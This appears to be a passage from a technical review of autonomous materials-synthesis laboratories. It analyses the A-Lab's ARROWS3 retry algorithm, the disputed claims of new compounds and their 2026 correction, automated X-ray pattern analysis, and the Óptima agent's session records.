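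The A-Lab collected 88 such entries during the campaign, including reactions with air and pairs that didn't react. Most of the reactions have only an upper limit on the temperature at which they start, because they had already happened at the lowest temperature tested.

These records let the algorithm skip experiments. If two mixtures give the same intermediates at low temperature, it assumes they will also give the same products at higher temperatures and tests only one further. In *Autonomous and dynamic precursor selection for solid-state materials synthesis*, Szymanski, Nevatia and colleagues (2023) count two sets of products as identical if their weight fractions differ by no more than 10%, because refinement isn't more precise than that.

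For example, the A-Lab skipped most of the possible experiments for CaTiNiP2O9. It could have tested 18 mixtures at four temperatures, for a total of 72 experiments. Calcium hydroxide was already known to turn into calcium oxide below 700 °C, so the A-Lab dropped the six mixtures containing the hydroxide, which left 48 experiments. It soon found that every remaining mixture formed one of two sets of intermediates, and that neither set reacted any further in four hours. The algorithm then stopped the search without running most of the 48.

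Finally, ARROWS3 ranks the untested mixtures by how much energy they should have left for the last step. If Δ*G* is the free energy change from the starting materials to the target, and Δ*G*(intermediates) is the part used up along the way, what remains is

Δ*G*′ = Δ*G* − Δ*G*(intermediates).

A more negative Δ*G*′ means a stronger driving force. In a separate test on one form of LiTiOPO4, a mixture started with a driving force of 58 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom. After it formed its intermediates at 400 °C, only 6 meV remained, and it yielded 17% of the target. Another mixture had 24 meV left for the last step and yielded 54%. ARROWS3 tests mixtures with a low driving force later instead of excluding them, because reaction rates also depend on things it doesn't calculate, such as how fast atoms diffuse.

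The inference about pairs can fail. If the sample melts, several substances can react at once, and if two reactions happen within the same 100 °C step, their order is unclear. According to the supplementary notes, the algorithm still runs in these cases, but less efficiently. The A-Lab has since begun to study pairs directly. For *The Precursor Genome* (2026), it heated starting materials two at a time, which leaves much less to infer. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026) uses such pairwise runs to estimate the temperatures at which reactions begin.

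### Six mixtures for CaFe2P2O9

The retries for CaFe2P2O9, an iron phosphate, are the team's main example of success. The A-Lab tried six mixtures:

| Mixture | Calcium source | Iron source | Phosphate source | Found at 800 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | CaCO3 | Fe2O3 | (NH4)2HPO4 | Ca3(PO4)2 and FePO4 |
| B | CaO | Fe2O3 | (NH4)2HPO4 | Same as A |
| C | Ca(OH)2 | Fe2O3 | (NH4)2HPO4 | Same as A |
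| D | CaO | Fe3O4 | NH4H2PO4 | Same as A |
| E | CaO | Fe2O3 | NH4H2PO4 | Similar to A |
| F | CaO | Fe3O4 | (NH4)2HPO4 | Peaks that matched no known phase |

The first four, the literature-based recipes, gave glassy samples with little of the target at 1,100 °C, probably because the samples had melted. When ARROWS3 repeated the recipes at 800 °C, all four formed calcium phosphate and iron phosphate. The reaction from these phosphates to the target would release only 8 meV per atom.

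The algorithm then proposed mixtures E and F. It expected both to form calcium phosphate, but it had no record of what their particular iron and phosphate sources would do together. E turned out to follow the same path as the first four. F gave an unfamiliar pattern at 800 °C, and at 900 °C it contained CaFe3P3O13. This compound can react with the remaining calcium oxide:

2 CaFe3P3O13 + CaO → 3 CaFe2P2O9

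That step has a driving force of 77 meV per atom, almost ten times as much. At 1,000 °C, mixture F produced the target at 75% yield, an increase of about 70 percentage points, and the search stopped.

The chemical diagnosis is convincing, and a person could easily have spent several more days varying the temperature of the first four mixtures. But ARROWS3 found the successful route by elimination. It avoided pairs already known to be bad and tried two for which it had no data, one of which worked. It hadn't predicted this route or the formation of CaFe3P3O13, and the 77 meV figure became relevant only after that compound had appeared.

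The published account also doesn't mention running the other five mixtures at 1,000 °C or repeating F. Mixture E had barely changed between 800 and 900 °C, so the ingredients probably did make the difference. Running mixture B or D at 1,000 °C would have tested this directly, since each differs from F in only one ingredient.

### How many compounds needed a retry

The A-Lab made 36 of its 57 targets, or 63%. *Author Correction*, which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published in January 2026, gives these figures in place of the original 41 of 58. About 30% of the 353 recipes produced their target.

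The literature-based first recipes produced 30 of the 36 compounds. Retries improved the yield of nine targets. Six of these had started at zero yield, and they make up the rest of the 36. First attempts at the other three had presumably produced some of the target already, so those three count among the 30.

Much of the A-Lab's resilience came from trying several recipes for each target from the start. If each recipe had an independent 30% chance of working, a target with five recipes would have an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵). The real chances weren't independent, because some targets are hard to make with any ingredients, and the overall success rate was below 83%. Even so, a laboratory can make many of its targets by varying the first batch of recipes, without diagnosing why any of them failed.

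The retries look more useful when judged only on the targets that needed them. Excluding four targets with inconclusive results, 23 had zero yield after the first recipes, and retries produced six of those, or about a quarter. Retries also used a good part of the laboratory's time. Each of the 57 targets had at most five first recipes, so at least 68 of the 353 runs were retries.

"Made" is also a looser standard than it may sound. It means that the team couldn't fit the diffraction pattern satisfactorily without including the target. Many of the samples contained prominent by-products, and the algorithm was designed to stop at a target yield of just over 50%. This standard is reasonable for finding out whether a predicted compound can exist, but measuring the compound's properties would often require a purer sample.

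### The 17 targets it didn't make

The team sorted the failures by probable cause:

| Probable cause | Targets | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Slow reactions | 11 | At least one step had a driving force of about 50 meV per atom or less |
| An ingredient evaporated | 1 (CaCr2P2O9) | The sample had lost much of its phosphorus |
| The product was glassy | 1 (Mo(PO3)5) | Samples melted and didn't crystallize |
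| Errors in the stability calculation | 3 (La5Mn5O16, YbMoO4, BaGdCrFeO6) | Known compounds came out wrongly unstable in two cases; a related error is suspected in the third |
| Target predicted to be metastable | 1 (Ta4PbO11) | More stable competitors formed instead |

People made these diagnoses after the campaign, and some rest on evidence the A-Lab couldn't collect. For CaCr2P2O9, the team used an electron microscope and found 0.37 phosphorus atoms per metal atom in a sample, instead of the 0.66 expected from the recipe, because some of the ammonium phosphate had evaporated before it could react. X-ray diffraction alone would show calcium phosphate and leftover chromium oxide, which looks like an ordinary incomplete reaction.

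"Slow reactions" is a less certain diagnosis. The calculated driving forces for some of these targets were only 7 or 8 meV per atom, so ordinary calculation errors could reverse their sign. In that case the target wouldn't be stable, and longer heating wouldn't help. Instability can't explain all 11 failures, though, because other chemists had already made at least two of the targets, Na3V3Cr2O12 and Ba4InSbO8, according to earlier reports listed in the supplementary notes.

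Some syntheses may have failed because the target's calculated stability was wrong. For one such target, BaGdCrFeO6, the A-Lab tried four mixtures at 1,000 °C and repeated them at 700 °C. It added a fifth mixture with a different barium source, found barium chromate again, and ran two of the mixtures at 800 °C. After these 11 runs it had found no new reaction path and recorded the synthesis as failed. Stopping there saved some experiments, but ARROWS3 takes the target's calculated stability as given, so it has no way to flag a compound that may not be worth pursuing.

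### Hotter furnaces and a mortar

A chemist faced with a slow reaction would usually heat the sample for longer or at a higher temperature, or grind it to bring unreacted grains into contact and then heat it again. ARROWS3 could do none of these. The holding time was fixed at four hours, the algorithm never went above the target's starting temperature, and the robots didn't return heated samples to the mixing station, so ARROWS3 searched for better ingredients even when the original ones might have been fine.

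The team therefore tried the usual remedies on the 11 slow targets. They repeated six syntheses at temperatures 100 or 200 °C higher. They ground the other five samples by hand in a mortar, mixed them again in a machine and reheated them. Y3Ga3In2O12 formed at 1,100 °C after failing at 1,000 °C, and Mg3NiO4 formed after regrinding and another four hours at 1,000 °C. Eight of the other nine samples showed no obvious change, and the team detected no target in the ninth.

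This brings the total to 38 of 57, or 67%. Szymanski and colleagues say the A-Lab could reach this rate with minor changes to its decision-making. That is fair for Y3Ga3In2O12, since a rule allowing one hotter run would be easy to add. But Mg3NiO4 would also require the robots to regrind a heated sample and put it back in the furnace. Neither compound should count towards what the A-Lab did by itself.

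The driving force didn't predict which samples would succeed when retried. The two successes had driving forces of only 12 and 11 meV per atom, while four targets with 35 to 50 meV per atom failed again. Eleven cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that driving force, which ARROWS3 uses to rank routes, may not help much in deciding when to heat for longer.

Published work would have been a better guide in these two cases. The supplementary notes cite an earlier synthesis of Y3Ga3In2O12 at 1,550 °C and another, at 1,200 °C, of a series of compounds that includes Mg3NiO4. The team had kept previous reports of the targets out of the recipe model to test it on unfamiliar compounds. In everyday use, there would be no reason to withhold them.

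More reactive starting materials might also have helped, but the A-Lab works in open air and had to use ones that are stable there. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a later platform that works in a glovebox and can make air-sensitive compounds.

### Whether another method would have done as well

During the campaign, the retry loop ran for days and sometimes found a route after all the initial recipes for a target had failed. For six targets, the yield rose from zero, which is more than a small fluctuation around the 50% threshold.

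The A-Lab's retries don't show that ARROWS3 was responsible for the gains, because there was no comparison group of failed targets that received the same number of extra runs chosen in some other way. Extra runs alone help, since the best yield so far can rise but never fall. Five more recipes from the literature model might also have rescued six targets, or a random choice among the untested mixtures might have rescued four. Some gains may have come from heating less, because the retries began at lower temperatures and some first samples had melted.

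Comparing ARROWS3 with random choice would have required more targets. If the A-Lab had split the 23 zero-yield targets about evenly between the two methods, a result of four successes against two could easily have been due to chance.

The best available comparison comes from the separate ARROWS3 study. Szymanski and colleagues tested every combination of 47 mixtures and four temperatures for the superconductor YBCO, 188 experiments in all. Ten of these gave the compound with no detectable impurity. The team then replayed the results to see how many experiments each method would have needed to find all ten:

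| Method | Experiments needed to find all ten |
|---|---|
| ARROWS3 | 87 |
| Bayesian optimization | 164 (average) |
| D-optimal design | 165 |
| Genetic algorithm | 167 (average) |

This is good evidence that ARROWS3 learned something useful about that set of compounds, but the methods it was compared with were weak. They barely beat testing the list in random order, which would take about 172 experiments on average. The team had described each ingredient to the Bayesian and genetic algorithms as an unrelated label, with no information about its composition. Versions that used some chemical information might have done much better.

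The A-Lab also stops at the first good route instead of trying to find them all. D-optimal design, which picks the experiments expected to be most informative for a simple statistical model, found three of the ten routes within its first 12 experiments. ARROWS3 was slower at first but overtook it after recording enough reactions. Most searches in the 17-day campaign were short, but the targets shared many ingredients, so reactions learned from one could help with the next. The YBCO test doesn't measure that benefit because it has only one target.

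More datasets of measured syntheses would allow fairer comparisons of retry methods without building a second A-Lab. *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026) provides one with 240 syntheses that put different targets through the same grid of conditions. It uses them to simulate a search in which a language model ranks the recipes. Because the outcomes are already known, anyone can test a retry algorithm and random choice on the same failures and count how many each one fixes.

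## Re-examination of the materials the A-Lab reported making

The A-Lab's total of 36 compounds from 57 targets is a corrected figure. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues originally reported 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, published in Nature on 29 November 2023. Chemists soon objected that most of the compounds were already known and that the X-ray patterns didn't support many of the identifications. Nature published a correction a little over two years after the paper appeared. The dispute matters for error handling because the A-Lab retries a synthesis only when its software classifies the result as a failure.

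### The claim and the first objections

The team found its targets by filtering the Materials Project, a public database of calculated materials. It started with compounds marked as theoretical, meaning they had no entry in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a catalogue of about 200,000 measured structures. It then removed any composition that appeared in a handbook of inorganic substances or in a collection of syntheses text-mined from more than 24,000 publications. The team acknowledged that these checks weren't exhaustive, but wrote that, to the best of its knowledge, no one had previously reported making 52 of the 58 targets.

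Checks like these can miss a known compound recorded in a slightly different form. One target was FeSb3Pb4O13. Chemists had described Pb2(Fe0.5Sb1.5)O6.5 in 1985, which is the same formula with every number halved, and the ICSD had an entry for it. In that entry, iron and antimony are randomly distributed over the same crystal positions. The Materials Project holds only structures in which each atom has a fixed place, so its ordered version counted as theoretical.

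Chemistry World (2024) reports that Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, wrote on X soon after publication that the paper had "very serious problems." According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he also sent Nature a letter with examples in which the calculated patterns differed greatly from the measured ones.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 and posted further data in support of the identifications. He wrote that he had no doubt a person could refine the patterns better, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That is a fair answer to a complaint about rough fits, which can still identify the right compound. It doesn't address Palgrave's main complaint, which was that many of these fits did not.

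Leslie Schoop, a materials chemist at Princeton, then asked Palgrave to work with her on a fuller analysis, which was published in March 2024. In that analysis, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the 41 compounds that the A-Lab had reported making by itself and the two that its team had obtained with manual help, and concluded that none of the 43 was a new material.

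### Refitting patterns from published graphs

The critics worked from the graphs in the A-Lab paper's supplementary information. Each graph showed the measured points, the calculated pattern and the difference between the two. The critics' digitizing software had trouble picking out the measured points, so they traced the other two curves and added them together to recover the measured pattern. They then fitted the reconstructed patterns with GSAS-II, the same refinement program the A-Lab used.

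Leeman and colleagues say this process was "certainly not ideal" and gave data of lower quality than the original. They didn't have the instrument settings, so they estimated the peak shapes from the patterns themselves. They don't claim their fits are definitive.

These limits most affect the critics' arguments that depend on slight differences in peak height, because digitizing a graph can blur a weak peak or alter its height by a few percent. Digitizing won't create or remove a strong peak, and readers can check the original graphs where the critics point to large peaks that the A-Lab's model left unexplained. The critics printed full refits for only 11 of the 43 samples. For most of the rest, they listed known compounds whose peaks seemed to match, and they note that they did not refine all of these.

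The A-Lab team itself had classified 36 of the 43 samples as successes and the other seven as partial successes, which contained less than 50% of the target by weight. The critics found at least one of four errors in 35 of the 36:

| Error | Compounds affected (of 36) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Very poor fit, often with strong peaks missing from the model | 18 | KBaPrWO6 |
| Fitted structure differs from the predicted one | 8 | KNaP6(PbO3)8, fitted with three metals sharing one position |
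| No evidence that the atoms are ordered as predicted | 24 | MgTi2NiO6 |
| Compound already reported | 3 | MgTi4(PO4)6, reported in 1993 |

The counts add up to more than 36 because many compounds have several errors. When the 35 compounds are sorted by their most serious problem, 18 have very poor fits, which cast doubt on whether the target was in the sample. For another 16, the listed errors concern only whether the atoms were ordered as predicted. The last, MgTi4(PO4)6, is on the list only because chemists had already reported it.

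Ba2ZrSnO6 is one of the poor fits, with several clear peaks that the A-Lab's model did not explain. The critics could account for all the obvious peaks with four known substances: two starting materials (tin oxide and zirconium oxide), BaSnO3 (44% by weight), and BaSn0.5Zr0.5O3 (21%). The last has the target's composition, but with tin and zirconium mixed at random. If these proportions are roughly right, the sample was mostly by-product and unreacted starting material, with some of the target in disordered form.

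The A-Lab's software could accept a fit like this because its refinement program had learned to minimize R-wp, the weighted mismatch over the whole pattern as a share of the total signal. Leeman and colleagues argue that no value of R-wp can show that a model is even approximately right. Slightly wrong peak shapes across the whole pattern can add as much to the mismatch as one peak that the model misses completely. A crystallographer would usually tolerate the slightly wrong shapes, but a missed peak means at best that the model lacks a component, and at worst that the whole structure is wrong.

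CaFe2P2O9, the A-Lab team's main example of a successful retry, is the only compound without a listed error, and the critics found its pattern convincing. Mineralogists described the same compound as a natural mineral, crocobelonite, in a 2023 paper published after the A-Lab team had submitted its own. The evidence that the retry algorithm found a working route to the compound has held up well.

The critics were willing to accept two more compounds, MnAgO2 and Y3In2Ga3O12, although they thought the fits were poor. By their count, the success rate was at most 3 of 58, or 5%.

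### Why disorder is hard to see

Cation disorder accounts for much of the disagreement. Cations are positively charged ions, mostly metals in these compounds. In an ordered crystal each metal has its own set of positions, while in a disordered one two or more metals share a set at random. Crystallographers describe a shared position by its average contents, such as 75% magnesium and 25% nickel. Each of these positions holds one atom, either magnesium or nickel, but X-rays scatter from a huge number of positions at once, so the diffraction pattern reflects the average.

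Ordering usually makes the repeating unit of a crystal larger or less symmetrical, and this can produce extra peaks. Take a cubic crystal with nickel at the corners of each cube and magnesium at the centers of the faces. At certain angles, the waves from the two kinds of position partly cancel, leaving an intensity proportional to

(*f*Ni − *f*Mg)²,

where *f* is how strongly an atom scatters X-rays, which is roughly its number of electrons. If the metals mix at random, both kinds of position have the same average *f*, so the waves cancel completely and the extra peaks vanish.

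The formula also shows why the test works for some pairs of metals and not others. Nickel has 28 electrons and magnesium 12, a difference of 16, while tin has 50 and antimony 51, a difference of 1. An extra peak caused only by the contrast between tin and antimony would be about 256 times weaker than one from nickel and magnesium, and in an eight-minute scan it would probably be too weak to distinguish from the noise.

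The A-Lab's Sn2Sb2Pb4O13 contains this pair. The calculated diffraction pattern of the predicted ordered compound is almost identical to that of Pb2SnSbO6.5, a disordered compound known since the 1980s. The critics fitted the A-Lab's data well using the known compound and a little tin oxide.

Sometimes the ordering peak was outside the range of the A-Lab's scans. In MgV4Cu3O14, the main sign of order is a peak at 9.3°, and the scans began at 10°. In other cases the peak would have been easy to see. Ordered Zn3Ni4(SbO6)2 should give a very strong peak at 17.9°, but the measured pattern matched the disordered version, which other chemists had already made.

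Neutron diffraction can often show whether the metals in a compound are ordered. Neutrons scatter from atomic nuclei instead of electrons, so two metals with similar numbers of electrons may scatter them quite differently. An earlier neutron study that Leeman and colleagues cite found that nickel slightly preferred the smaller of two metal positions in two nickel-containing phosphates. This shows that metals can be partially ordered, rather than perfectly ordered or completely random.

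The predicted structures were ordered because density functional theory, the standard method for calculating them, needs a whole atom at every position in a repeating cell. Approximating a random mixture takes much more computing, and the Materials Project doesn't do it as far as the critics know. A database built this way tends to list ordered versions of compounds that form disordered in a furnace. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that many of the A-Lab's products gave identical patterns. The laboratory had made several variants of the same structure with different metals, and the software counted each new composition as a new compound.

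### Nickel in Mg3NiO4

Mg3NiO4 is a useful test case because any ordering of its nickel and magnesium would be easy to detect, and its composition can be estimated from the edge length of its cubic unit cell. It is one of the two targets that the A-Lab failed to make but its team then made by regrinding and reheating the sample. The Materials Project predicted the ordered structure described above, with nickel at the corners of the cube and magnesium on its faces. That structure should give an extra diffraction peak at about 21.1°.

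The measured pattern didn't have this peak. The structure file that the A-Lab team supplied with its fit also had the two metals mixed at random. The team had therefore already dropped the predicted ordering in practice, although the paper listed the synthesis as a success for the original target.

The critics then worked out how much nickel the sample contained. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide have the same cubic structure as table salt, and they can mix in any proportion to form a solid solution. The edge of the cubic cell is 4.214 Å (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter) in pure magnesium oxide and 4.1718 Å in pure nickel oxide. According to Vegard's law, the edge of a mixture changes in proportion to its composition. The sample's edge was 4.20311 Å, so the nickel share is

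*x* = (4.214 − 4.20311) / (4.214 − 4.1718) = 0.01089 / 0.0422 ≈ 0.26.

The recipe contained one nickel atom for every three magnesium atoms, a nickel share of 0.25. An error of 0.001 Å in the cell edge would change the result by more than two percentage points, so the agreement is as close as anyone could expect.

The powder therefore had the right composition and basic structure, with the metals in random positions. The material was also already known. In their corrected supplementary information, Szymanski and colleagues cite a 1992 study of this series of mixtures, whose samples ranged from 6% to 86% nickel.

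A rough calculation suggests that the furnace was always likely to produce the disordered version. Random mixing raises a crystal's entropy, which lowers its free energy at high temperature. For a mixture with a quarter nickel, ideal mixing lowers the free energy at temperature *T* by −*kT*(0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75) per metal atom, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 °C this is about 62 meV per metal atom, or 31 meV per atom counting oxygen. The calculated driving force for forming the ordered compound was only 11 meV per atom. The ideal figure ignores any energy increase from mixing, but it is large enough that a prediction that leaves out mixing entropy is a poor guide to which version will form.

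Solid solutions also make it harder for software to tell a target from a by-product. The A-Lab's list of learned reactions includes magnesium oxide and nickel oxide combining to form MgNiO2, the half-nickel member of the same series. In disordered form, the target and this by-product have the same set of peaks, and near 43° their positions differ by only about 0.15°. The average error in the A-Lab's predicted cell sizes for its targets would move the same peak by about 0.27°, so an automated reading could easily mistake one compound for the other.

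### What the 2026 correction changed

Dairaghi reports in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* that the correction came out in January 2026. The team removed one compound, Zn2Cr3FeO8, because the training data had included it by mistake, which left 40 successes from 57 targets. The team then refined the diffraction patterns again by hand and judged four of the 40 inconclusive from XRD alone, because the target's pattern was too similar to those of other known phases. This reduced the total to 36. The number of recipes that produced their target also fell, from 130 of 355 to about 106 of 353.

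Szymanski and colleagues manually reanalyzed the original measurements. They checked whether any known phase other than the target could account for the target's peaks and, if so, compared how well the two fit. They also added by-products that the A-Lab's software had missed. For targets that might be solid solutions, they estimated the composition from the size of the unit cell, much as the critics had done for Mg3NiO4. They report that in all 36 cases, only fits that included the target were satisfactory. Reviewers chosen by Nature assessed the new fits.

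This re-analysis is better evidence than the A-Lab's own analysis. It also has an advantage over the critics' refits because the team had the original data and knew its instrument. However, the people doing the fits knew which compound they were looking for, and they had no new measurements.

The critics' 36 compounds and the corrected 36 are different sets. The critics' list includes Zn2Cr3FeO8 and the two compounds that needed manual help, but omits the seven partial successes. The corrected list excludes those three compounds and draws on the partial successes. The lists share between 29 and 33 compounds, depending on which four targets the team found inconclusive. The critics' finding of errors in 35 of 36 compounds therefore applies to their own list, not to the 36 that the correction confirms.

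Dairaghi writes that the manual inspection revealed a misattribution rate of 12%. This figure appears to be based on the drop from 41 compounds to 36 (5 of 41). But the team removed one of the five because of the training data, and it describes the other four as ambiguous rather than wrong. By the team's own standard, 4 of 40 reported successes, or 10%, were too uncertain to count.

### How many of the compounds were already known

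The correction also withdrew the claim of novelty, removing "novel" from the title and changing "autonomous materials discovery" in the abstract to "autonomous materials synthesis." Szymanski and colleagues explain that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science," and that readers had misinterpreted this.

That explanation is only partly convincing. The 2023 paper did define its targets as new to the laboratory, but it added in the same sentence that 52 of the 58 had no previous synthesis reports, which is a statement about the scientific literature. It also described the result as more than two new materials a day.

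In place of that statement, the corrected supplementary information has a table of earlier reports. It lists work on the same or closely related compositions for 44 of the 57 targets. Sorting the targets by whether the table gives an earlier report produces a striking difference:

| Earlier report of the same or a related composition | Targets | Listed as made |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 44 | 38 |
| None found | 13 | 4 |

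The right-hand column is a generous count because it includes the four inconclusive compounds and the two that needed manual help. Even so, the success rate was about 86% where chemists had already made something similar and 31% where they had not. One reason is probably that a compound somebody has made before is known to be possible, while a new prediction may be wrong.

The four compounds without an earlier report are CaNi(PO3)4, KBaGdWO6, KBaPrWO6 and Mn7(P2O7)4. The critics considered the fits for the last three too poor to count as evidence. They said the pattern for CaNi(PO3)4 is nearly identical to that of the known compound Ni2(PO3)4, so it cannot show whether any calcium entered the crystal. The team's manual fits may have improved on this, but there is little public evidence that the A-Lab made a previously unreported compound.

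The earlier reports of these compounds affect how impressive the campaign looks as chemistry more than as automation. The team had kept those reports out of the recipe model, so the laboratory still had to find recipes for compounds it had no record of.

### What remains in dispute

In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues answer the objection about ordering mainly by defining success. They now state in the main text that a synthesis succeeds if it forms "either an ordered or partially disordered version" of the target, provided the disordered version keeps the same crystal structure and overall composition. In the 2023 paper, they had already mentioned refitting some patterns with disordered structures, but only in the methods section.

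Under this rule, most of the 16 objections that concern only ordering no longer hold. The critics had already rejected such a rule because they consider an ordered compound and its disordered counterpart different materials. They point out that disorder changes the magnetic and electrical properties of spinels and the catalytic properties of perovskites, two large families of oxides.

Which side is right depends on the purpose of the synthesis. A disordered product is a reasonable success if the aim was to test whether a robot could find a recipe that combines certain elements into one crystalline phase. It is much weaker evidence if the aim was to test a calculation, because the calculation concerned the stability of an ordered structure that didn't form. The corrected paper still presents its success rate as showing that calculations can identify materials that can be made. The disordered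 products support this only loosely, in that the calculations picked out workable compositions.

The new rule doesn't resolve the poor fits. For these, the A-Lab team has published new fits that include the target, while the critics had proposed mixtures of known compounds to explain the old ones. An independent comparison that fits both models to the original data in the same way would help, though in some cases it wouldn't be enough.

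The A-Lab's X-ray pattern does not establish that it made K2TiCr(PO4)3. The critics classed this compound under ordering, not as a poor fit, but they could also explain its pattern as a mixture of chromium oxide and K2Ti2(PO4)3, which has the same structure but no chromium. The oxide accounted for peaks that the A-Lab's original model had missed. If they are right, the chromium would never have entered the target. Titanium has 22 electrons and chromium has 24, so X-rays barely distinguish them. The corrected supplementary information cites a 2002 study in which chemists made K2CrTi(PO4)3 and found the two metals mixed. That study shows that the compound can exist, but not that the A-Lab made it. An electron microscope that maps the elements grain by grain could show whether the chromium was inside the phosphate or in separate oxide grains.

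The team used this technique on one of its failed syntheses to find out where the phosphorus had gone. The critics argue that measuring a new material's composition is as important as measuring its structure, and the corrected paper recommends adding electron microscopy to future platforms. Microscopy would be most useful for the samples counted as successes, since nobody otherwise has a reason to re-examine them.

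Leeman and colleagues cite work by Yamamoto and others, who later made Ba6Na2Ta2V2O17, one of the A-Lab's reported successes, in a different laboratory. They solved its structure and found that its layers stack in a different sequence from the predicted one. Chemists had reported the predicted type of stacking in 2003, and the corrected paper relies on their report. Under the A-Lab team's own rule, a different crystal structure wouldn't count as a success, so this compound needs re-examination.

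### A false success ends the search

A laboratory that mistakes a failed synthesis for a success does not try to correct it. For example, the A-Lab's 50% rule ends the search as soon as the software reports enough of the target, even if the target is absent.

The original campaign counted Ba2ZrSnO6, for example, as a success and moved on. If the critics' figure of 21% is about right, a correct reading would have triggered more attempts. Much of the sample was still unreacted tin and zirconium oxide, so heating it for longer might have been enough.

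Repeated attempts make the problem worse. Suppose the software wrongly reports success for 5% of failed samples, and a difficult target gets ten attempts. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false success would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The real figure could be well below or above this, because the same easily misidentified phases recur and errors for one target would tend to repeat. But a procedure that stops at the first reported success will accumulate false ones, particularly for the hardest targets, which get the most attempts.

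A wrong reading can also affect other searches. The A-Lab's retry algorithm, ARROWS3, uses a shared list of reactions to decide which recipes to skip. Two of the 88 entries have a disputed target as their product. One entry gives Ba2ZrSnO6 as the product of Ba2SnO4 and zirconium oxide. The other gives KMn3O6, which the critics think was more likely one or more known layered oxides of potassium and manganese. The effect on this campaign was probably small because few other targets contained the same combinations of elements. In a list that grows for years, an early mistake could still rule out good recipes after people have forgotten its source.

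More retries wouldn't have fixed every problem. When a sample has the right composition but its metals are disordered, changing the starting materials may well produce the same disordered crystal again. Ordering often requires slow cooling or long heating at a moderate temperature, so that the atoms have time to move to their preferred positions. The A-Lab's fixed four-hour heating wasn't designed for this, and its algorithm had no category for samples with the right composition but the wrong arrangement. A useful automated diagnosis would have to distinguish this case from both success and failure.

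The human re-analysis came too late to help the campaign. Szymanski and colleagues state that it was only an outside check and did not inform the A-Lab's decisions. If someone had reviewed the reported successes each evening, the laboratory could have returned to the doubtful ones while their ingredients were still loaded. The A-Lab processed about 21 samples a day, and fewer than a third produced their target, so one experienced crystallographer could have managed the work.

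### Software that keeps several answers

The A-Lab group's later analysis program, Dara, addresses part of this problem by keeping more than one explanation of a pattern. Fei and colleagues designed it to stop people from overlooking alternatives. The critics had made a similar point, that researchers should test whether known materials explain a pattern before concluding that a sample contains a new one.

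Dara builds its explanations through a branching search. It adds a candidate phase to the model, identifies the peaks that remain unexplained, and uses them to choose which phases to try next. This keeps the number of combinations manageable. It fits each remaining combination by Rietveld refinement with a program called BGMN, discards those with a very poor fit, groups the rest by composition and structure, and shows the user a ranked list.

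In the 2023 campaign, by contrast, the software gave the retry algorithm only its best identification and a confidence score, not the second-best match. A 50% rule could work much better with a list of possible identifications. The laboratory might stop only if every good explanation contained enough of the target, and otherwise take a longer scan, make a second kind of measurement or ask a person. Dairaghi reports that the group's updated framework flags ambiguous results for a human expert.

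Dara can't remove an ambiguity in the measurement itself. If the ordered and disordered versions of a compound have almost the same pattern, both will fit, and ranking them by R-wp would give a false sense of precision. Dara also depends on its reference structures. If the disordered version is missing from the candidates, the ordered one may look like the only good answer, which is roughly what happened with the database of predictions in 2023.

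Other automated tools are also starting to use more than one measure of fit. *MatDiffract* (2026) describes a platform that retrieves likely structures from a database and refines each one automatically. It judges them by R-wp, the remaining mismatch and the positions of the expected peaks, so a model that misses a peak is less likely to pass. The paper compares the platform with JADE, a widely used commercial program, on 875 measured patterns.

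That is a far broader test than the eight patterns of one compound on which the A-Lab's refinement program was trained, but the identification test used single-phase samples. The A-Lab's disputed samples were mostly mixtures, often with leftover ingredients and by-products whose peaks overlapped the target's. For a retry loop, the most useful accuracy figure would be how often a tool reports the target in a mixture that doesn't contain it. Measuring this would require samples of known composition, including deliberate near-misses such as a disordered version of the target or the same structure missing one metal.

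## Session records of agents that run whole campaigns

Outsiders found most of the problems in the A-Lab's results by working backwards from published graphs. An agent that runs a campaign leaves more to check because it records its plans, the code it ran and its explanation of each result. Some teams now publish these session records with their papers. The records often show who noticed a fault and what information the agent had at the time, details that abstracts rarely have room for.

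*La Agente Óptima*, which a group led from the University of Toronto released in September 2026, is a particularly detailed example. Coscientist's developers had described single episodes, but the Toronto group ran its agent, Óptima, through whole campaigns on two physical platforms and published data and accounts of the sessions. The shorter campaign is more instructive because the agent and the experimentalist each found a different cause for what went wrong.

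### A fixed program with an agent on call

A user gives Óptima a goal in ordinary language. A coordinating agent interprets the goal and hands the technical work to a specialist agent, which writes a Python program to run the campaign. The program repeatedly gets the next conditions from a Bayesian optimization service, sends them to the laboratory, waits for the result and returns it to the service. A monitor filters the program's output and wakes the coordinating agent when a result needs interpreting or the plan needs changing.

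This arrangement keeps the routine work consistent because a program applies the same rules to every result. The drawback is that it also repeats any bad rule consistently. The arrangement makes the work easier to inspect too, because the optimization service stores the model's prediction, its uncertainty and the score that led to each suggestion.

### A missing measurement recorded as 180°

The first physical platform, RAISE, mixes liquids, places a droplet on a surface and photographs it against a light. Software traces the droplet's outline to find the contact angle, the angle at which the liquid's edge meets the surface. This angle is small when the droplet spreads out and reaches 180° when it forms a perfect bead. The operator asked for a mixture of ethanol and the detergent sodium dodecyl sulfate (SDS) with a contact angle of 65° ± 1°, and approved the work in small steps.

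Óptima started with two mixtures chosen from the literature, which brought it to 71.4°. The optimizer later suggested a mixture with 60% ethanol by volume, which RAISE couldn't make because the stock solutions and the size of the wells allowed only about 50%. The specialist's program had a rule to enter every failed evaluation as 180°.

Because the optimizer's model is smooth, that one very bad value lowered its predictions for all nearby points. The next eight suggestions all contained less than 20% ethanol. The best result of the campaign eventually came from the highest ethanol concentration RAISE could make.

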